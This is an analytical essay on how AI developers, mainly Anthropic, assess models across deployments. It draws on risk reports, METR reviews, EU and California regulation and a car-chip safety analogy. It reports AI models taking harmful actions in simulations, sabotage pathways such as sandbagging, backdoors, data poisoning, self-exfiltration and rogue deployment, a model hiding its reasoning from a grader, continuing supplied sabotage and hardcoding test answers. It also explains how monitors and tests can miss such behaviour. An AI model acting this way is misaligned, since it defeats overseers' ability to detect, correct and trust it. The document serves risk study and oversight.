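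Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated too. The simulation could therefore make the models look either safer or more dangerous than they are, so a developer wouldn't know in which direction to correct the results.

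Anthropic's audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. The company has since added such a test, and says that building evaluations that represent a system's behaviour in deployment is still an open research problem.

### Evidence from pilot use

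In a pilot, people give the system real work, so the system recognising a test is no longer an issue. Anthropic relies on monitored internal use as its main protection against misleading tests. Its experience with Mythos Preview seems to justify this, since the most concerning behaviour in the early pilot appeared during complex internal work, not in the evaluation suite.

Pilots also provide many trials with little extra work, because the tasks needed doing anyway. A pilot with 100,000 completions a day would reach three million in a month. If monitors that reliably catch failures found none, and the completions were close enough to independent, this would support an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate for work of the same kind.

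A successful pilot would provide very little evidence about other kinds of work. Anthropic notes that pilot use may be less varied and less hostile than its evaluations, and so may not reveal behaviour that appears only in strange or extreme situations. Anthropic's latest audit missed a misaligned model that would have behaved well throughout a pilot based on current use. A developer who gives the agent a new credential after a successful pilot starts with hardly any evidence about how the agent will use it.

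Pilot deployments can also do harm. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not know how much risk Mythos Preview posed when it first deployed the model internally.

A developer may also fail to notice an incident during a pilot or a test. Anthropic's first search for incidents, which covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations, missed a set in which the models had internet access. The company found a fourth incident in that set in August, seven months after it happened. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and other evaluations, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged. It found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

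A search on that scale could reveal very rare events if the reviewer recognised them. But new monitors that Anthropic tried, which read a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen caught it.

### Which demands tests can meet today

Tests can already show much of what deploying a chat assistant requires. Flattery, for example, appears in ordinary replies, and the agent in the AuditBench study could reliably identify it just by chatting. A few thousand varied conversations could give a useful bound on how often an assistant flatters users, provided that someone thinks to look for it. OpenAI did not think to do so before it released the flattering GPT-4o update.

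Tests can also give a developer good reason not to deploy an agent. If a model takes severely harmful actions in 30% of simulated runs, ten runs have about a 97% chance of including at least one such action. The model might behave differently with real tools, but the developer would need a good explanation of why before giving it any.

Showing that an agent is safe enough is much harder. With extensive monitoring, a developer can support the claim that an agent very rarely fails visibly in work it already does. But tests cannot yet show that the chance of it having a hidden aim is below 0.1%. After its audits, monitoring and internal pilot, Anthropic claimed only "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would increase the risk, and there is no accepted way to turn that phrase into a probability.

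When a single failure would be irreversible, a developer cannot safely show that failures are rare enough by running more tests with real access. To show that an agent destroys a company's records less than once in a million tasks, the developer would have to give it about three million opportunities to destroy them. Testing on simulated records would avoid the danger, but the developer would then have to show that the agent treats real records the same way.

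## How published assessments treat one model in several deployments

Developers release models long before tests can establish what the models' goals are, so they need another argument that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic published detailed arguments of this kind for three Claude models between October 2025 and April 2026, followed by a company-wide report in August. All three models were used in several deployments at once, so the company had to decide how much of its evidence applied to each deployment.

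Anthropic's question was whether a model's misaligned actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. The model wouldn't have to cause the catastrophe itself. It might falsify a safety experiment, for example, and lead people to trust a dangerous successor. The company divided the question into "pathways", and six of them appear in the reports on all three models:

- diffuse sandbagging, in which the model deliberately does safety research a little badly, over and over;
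- targeted sabotage, in which it tampers with a few important experiments;
- code backdoors, which later misaligned models could find and use;
- data poisoning, in which it corrupts the training data of its successors;
- self-exfiltration, in which it copies a model's weights to an outside server and runs there;
- rogue internal deployment, in which it runs a copy of itself unmonitored on Anthropic's own systems for a long period.

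### Claude Opus 4 and the argument from limited ability

Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4 was based on three claims. Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across interactions, although it might still misbehave in rare contexts.

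The claims about ability carry over fairly well between deployments. A model that can't keep a long plan secret inside Anthropic probably can't do so at a bank either, whatever its goals are. But these claims give much less assurance against harms that take one simple step. The pathway Anthropic found hardest to rule out for Opus 4 was a leak of the company's confidential information onto the internet, which would need little skill and only a handful of successes.

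In a small test, Opus 4 came across documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. It leaked nothing in 110 runs, ten for each of 11 scenarios. Even if those runs were independent, the true leak rate in such scenarios could be almost 3%, by the 3/n rule. The test also used a system prompt like Claude Code's. In other simulations with more unusual prompts, Opus 4 had reported extreme wrongdoing to outsiders, so the result might not hold for a customer who wrote a different prompt.

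Another of Anthropic's tests found a sharper contrast. Opus 4 never took the initiative to copy itself to an outside server, even when the test made success look very likely. But when the test placed it on an outside server with an altered system prompt, it was very likely to keep pursuing whatever goals the prompt gave it, and it did not seem to treat operating there without authorisation as a problem. Testing only whether it would copy itself would therefore have revealed little about how it would behave on an outside server.

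Anthropic also considered the use of Opus 4 by other AI developers and by governments. For governments, it rated restricted access as a "strong" protection because it expected them to adopt AI cautiously. Anthropic had limited means of checking this forecast. It acknowledged that customers who use the API "can connect Claude to whatever powerful affordances they like" and may not tell the company what those affordances can do.

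### Claude Opus 4.6 and the claim that behaviour stays the same

By February 2026, the argument from limited ability had become harder to make. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a model that could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, though not with full reliability. The company now made four claims:

- its usual training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals;
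- its assessment had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6;
- the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment;
- the model had limited ability to reason without leaving a visible trace or to carry out complex long-term plans.

Ability still mattered, but more of the argument now depended on the model's goals.

An appendix almost directly addresses whether one model needs one assessment or several. Anthropic reports that its past models had not behaved differently in major, safety-relevant ways across internal testing, wide internal use, ordinary external use and high-stakes external use. Problems that customers encountered, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 hardcoding answers to pass coding tests, had generally also appeared before release.

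If this is right, it is some of the best evidence available for assessing a model once, but the evidence is weakest where the stakes are hardest to see. Anthropic's automatic monitors did not cover external deployments, so it relied on user reports and other indirect signs for those. Users would probably notice if an agent deleted their files, but they might never notice if a model slanted a briefing for a government minister. For governments and other AI developers, Anthropic also drew on "a few very lightweight assessments" of whether the model's propensities would change in those settings.

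The claim also does not rule out context-dependent misalignment on rare inputs. Anthropic acknowledged that its case against such misalignment was weaker than its case against coherent goals and depended more on which scenarios it had tested.

In the February report, Anthropic also lowered its rating of restricted access as a protection in government use from strong to moderate. It added that its conclusion would be open to doubt if it learned that any language model could heavily influence high-stakes decisions in a major government that used Claude. Such a discovery could undermine the conclusion without any change to Opus 4.6.

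### Claude Mythos Preview and the loss of limited access

For Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic split the risk into the chance that the model would attempt something harmful and the chance that the attempt would succeed. This separates what a developer might learn once about a model from what depends on the deployment. For example, if there were a 1% chance that a model would attempt sabotage and a 10% chance that an attempt would get past Anthropic's monitoring, the overall risk would be 0.1%. At a company with no monitoring, where an attempt might succeed 80% of the time, the same model would pose a risk of 0.8%. The 1% could also change if the model's goals depend on context.

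For Mythos Preview's deployment inside Anthropic, limited access no longer offered much reassurance. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to do most of what the six pathways involved. Anthropic wrote that it could not "rely solely on limited affordances" to rule out any of them. It used sandboxes or automatic blocking for its most autonomous agents, but had not tested these safeguards against the pathways and thought the model could probably get past at least one safeguard.

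Anthropic left external use out of this assessment because only a small group of customers had the model, and the company judged that this made the risk from external use too low to consider. That is a reasonable way to limit an assessment, but the result applies only to the limited release. If Anthropic had later sold the same model to everyone, its evidence about the model's goals would still have been useful, but it would have had no current analysis of sabotage inside governments or rival AI companies.

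The decision is also easier to defend for the final version of the model than for earlier ones. All the severe incidents Anthropic observed involved earlier versions, built before some of the company's most effective training. Staff had used those versions extensively, and the company had shared them with some outside pilot users.

#### Why a new scaffold could undo the conclusion

When an assessment finds no dangerous propensities, the model may have none, it may have hidden them, or the tests may not have brought them out. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to have hidden any. In one test, an automated investigator tried to extract a password over long conversations, and none of the company's recent models could reliably keep it secret.

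Anthropic found it harder to rule out that its tests had missed something. It relied largely on pilot use, which probably included opportunities for every pathway. It thought the remaining risk came from changes in how staff used the model, such as heavy use of "some as-yet-unused internal scaffold" that might bring out new behaviour. New software around the model might, for example, give it a lasting memory. This matters because Anthropic's audit missed a test model that misbehaved only after using the same memory file across several contexts.

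An engineer could therefore weaken the assessment in an afternoon without changing the model's weights. Anthropic named new training runs as a reason to repeat its analysis, but it did not commit to repeating it for a new scaffold, although its own reasoning suggests it should.

Outside testers found further signs that circumstances affected the model's behaviour. In a business simulation where Andon Labs told models to maximise profits, an early version of Mythos Preview was much more aggressive than Opus 4.6. When another partner had models continue AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, the early version was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to carry on the sabotage. Anthropic did not think either result applied directly to its pathways, because one came from a simulation about profit and the other began with misbehaviour the testers had supplied. But the second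 situation can also arise in real use, when an agent takes over work that another agent has corrupted.

### How the ratings changed

For each pathway, Anthropic rated how much protection came from the model probably lacking a harmful propensity and how much came from monitoring and similar safeguards. The table gives the propensity rating first and the safeguards rating second.

| Pathway | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
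|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | strong, weak | strong, weak | moderate, weak |
| Targeted sabotage | moderate, moderate | moderate, moderate | moderate, moderate |
| Code backdoors | moderate, moderate | moderate, moderate | moderate, moderate |
| Data poisoning | strong, moderate | strong, moderate | moderate, weak |
| Self-exfiltration | moderate, strong | moderate, moderate | moderate, weak |
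| Rogue internal deployment | moderate, weak | moderate, weak | weak, weak |

None of these ratings improved from one model to the next, although Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model. The protection that monitoring gave against self-exfiltration fell from strong to weak. The last row makes Mythos Preview look slightly worse than it should, because Anthropic also thought the model was moderately unlikely to use a rogue deployment for anything harmful.

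The labels are informal, so a change from "strong" to "moderate" doesn't correspond to a fixed change in probability. They still suggest that a developer finds the same kind of evidence less reassuring as a model becomes more capable, even if its observed behaviour improves. Similarly, Anthropic said it gave its experience with earlier models less weight than before, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than those between previous releases.

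### What METR accepted and disputed

Anthropic gave METR unredacted versions of its reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Opus 4 was low. Its main disagreement was that the model might do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its written thoughts. METR considered this unlikely, but such reasoning would weaken monitoring in every deployment that depends on reading those thoughts.

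There has since been at least one real example. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the think tank IST, reports that during one training episode Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the system grading it, but wrote none of this in its scratchpad.

METR also questioned how much a model's limits depend on the model itself. It thought that Opus 4 might reliably do software tasks of at least an hour with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR did not consider this strong evidence of danger, partly because such scaffolds would be impractical. Still, a customer with enough money might have used one to take Opus 4 past the limits that Anthropic's argument assumed.

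In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, METR again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it was "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from the assessment. METR expected models to be able to recognise artificial scenarios, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's autonomous abilities, because that evidence came mainly from a small survey of employees.

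METR was more confident in the conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That reasoning is sensible in a review written after release, but a developer can't use it to justify the release.

METR recommended that Anthropic add large-scale use of Claude by another major AI developer to its list of circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusion. The other developer's safeguards might be weaker, so the same model might have better opportunities for sabotage there. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing frontier models, but Anthropic admitted that privacy limits how well it can enforce this.

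METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR's agreement about sabotage is somewhat more informative because METR did not accept everything Anthropic submitted. A post from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, suggests a different reason to accept the low risk ratings: models at the level of Mythos Preview seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before anyone assessed them. If so, confidence in the low ratings has not yet depended much on these assessments.

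### A safeguard that was missing from one deployment

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", also disclosed Model 2, a model the company had no plans to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A developer that assessed models only before release would never have assessed it, even though a model used only inside the company can have access to sensitive research and large amounts of computing power.

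The report also revealed a failure that no test of a model's goals could have found. Since May 2025, Anthropic had released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but the classifiers did not run on the company's chats with contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* recounts that the company did not notice the gap for eleven months and retroactively gave the related risk a worse rating.

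This gap was in protection against human misuse, so it isn't evidence about the models' goals. But the same mistake could happen with safeguards against misalignment. Anthropic's conclusions covered a model together with its safeguards, and one deployment lacked a safeguard. Someone could have found the problem by checking that deployment, perhaps with little effort.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not have to publish many of these details. Companies that publish less may have had similar failures.

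### What Europe and California require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to explain to regulators why the systemic risks from its model are acceptable, and to describe foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

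The company must update its report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The code's examples include material changes in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, such as access to additional tools, and in how people use the model or build it into other systems. Giving a chat model administrator credentials could therefore require an update even if its weights stayed the same. The code does not specify how similar two goals can be before an assessment must distinguish them, or how improbable a bad goal must be.

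California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, deals more with what happens inside the company. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

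These duties could apply even to a model that a company does not release. For public releases, SB 53 requires a report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A customer who connects an unmodified model to a payment system would not obviously trigger that requirement. The European wording covers such a change better, if the developer finds out about it.

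### Shared evidence and a check of each deployment

A developer could assess a model once and match that assessment to each deployment. The assessment would gather evidence about the model's training, abilities, known misbehaviour and audit results, and state what that evidence assumes about the model's use. Before each deployment, someone would check whether those assumptions hold there. If they did, the earlier conclusion would apply. Otherwise, the developer could restore the missing condition, run extra tests or refuse the deployment.

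Anthropic's reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 each include a table of claims that the report's argument depends on, with examples of what would undermine them. One example is a deployment in which a pathway clearly applies but fewer than 25 technical staff can see much of what the model does. Another is an important safety research function in which no human expert regularly reviews the model's work in depth. A newly fine-tuned model in wide use would need at least a partial reassessment. Anthropic made an exception for small "patches" that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and that it does not expect to change the relevant behaviours.

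The tables can lead to different conclusions for different models. Anthropic used its pilot table to decide that the report on Opus 4 also covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

A calculation shows why the checks matter more when the stakes are high. Suppose the shared evidence supports a 0.05% chance that a model has an unacceptable goal if the assumptions hold, and a 5% chance if one of them fails. If f is the probability that an assumption fails in a particular deployment, the overall chance is

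0.05% × (1 − f) + 5% × f.

For f = 2%, this comes to about 0.15%, which is above the agent's threshold of 0.1% from the earlier example. Two thirds of that risk comes from the possibility that an assumption is false. If the developer did enough extra testing to halve the 0.05%, the total would still be about 0.12%, so it would be better to check the deployment until f was below about 1%. The developer of a chat assistant with a threshold of 20% could skip this check, because the risk would be only 5% even if an assumption certainly failed.

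The design depends heavily on who writes the assumptions. In the pilot report, Anthropic allowed small-scale use of a new model before its assessment was complete, as long as any real-world access had "hands-on human oversight". Four months later, the corresponding condition required "meaningful oversight or monitoring", which an automated system might satisfy. The change may have been reasonable, since people can't watch every action of a model that works for hours. But a company under commercial pressure could also loosen its assumptions until every deployment passed.

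### Car parts for an unknown car

Carmakers and their suppliers have a formal version of this arrangement in ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers normally begin with a particular system in a particular kind of vehicle. They identify the hazards a malfunction could cause and rate each by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid it. The rating determines how rigorous the engineering must be.

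A chipmaker can't do this, because it doesn't know which cars will contain its chips. The standard lets it develop a chip as a "safety element out of context". The chipmaker assumes certain safety requirements and facts about the rest of the car, develops the chip on that basis, and documents the assumptions for its customers. It might assume, for example, that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes. A carmaker that wants to use the chip must then check the assumptions against its own design. If the car has no such circuit, the carmaker can add one, or the two companies can work out what else has to change.

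The supplier can also meet the strictest level in the standard, so that it can sell the same chip for brakes and for less critical systems. This resembles a single strict assessment of an AI model. The carmaker still has to check, because even a chip developed to the strictest level may be unsafe in a car that lacks something the supplier assumed it would have.

The comparison works best for affordances and safeguards. A model's developer could assume that its monitors cover every action, that agents can't message each other and that no agent can change its own permissions. A customer's engineers could test each assumption. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the assumption that OpenAI's agents were isolated had already failed once and needed checking again after the repair.

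Listing assumptions for customers to check works much less well for an AI system's goals than for a chip. A chip's designers know roughly what it depends on, such as voltage and temperature, so they know which assumptions to list. But nobody could have predicted that a model trained on recipes would become misaligned when users mentioned a fishing trip. A developer can't ask customers to rule out a trigger it doesn't know about, so a customer might confirm every assumption on the list and still have a dangerous system.

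Like the vial inspector, a chip can't interfere with its own safeguards. If an agent might interfere with its safeguards, the customer would need to keep checking it while it worked, using monitors it could not access.

The customers also differ. A carmaker usually buys a chip to build into a product over several years and has engineers who can read the supplier's documents, whereas anyone with an API key can connect a model to new tools in minutes. An AI developer could require its largest customers to do the checks and report the results, and could limit what the others connect. Once it has published a model's weights, it can only publish the assumptions too and hope that people read them.
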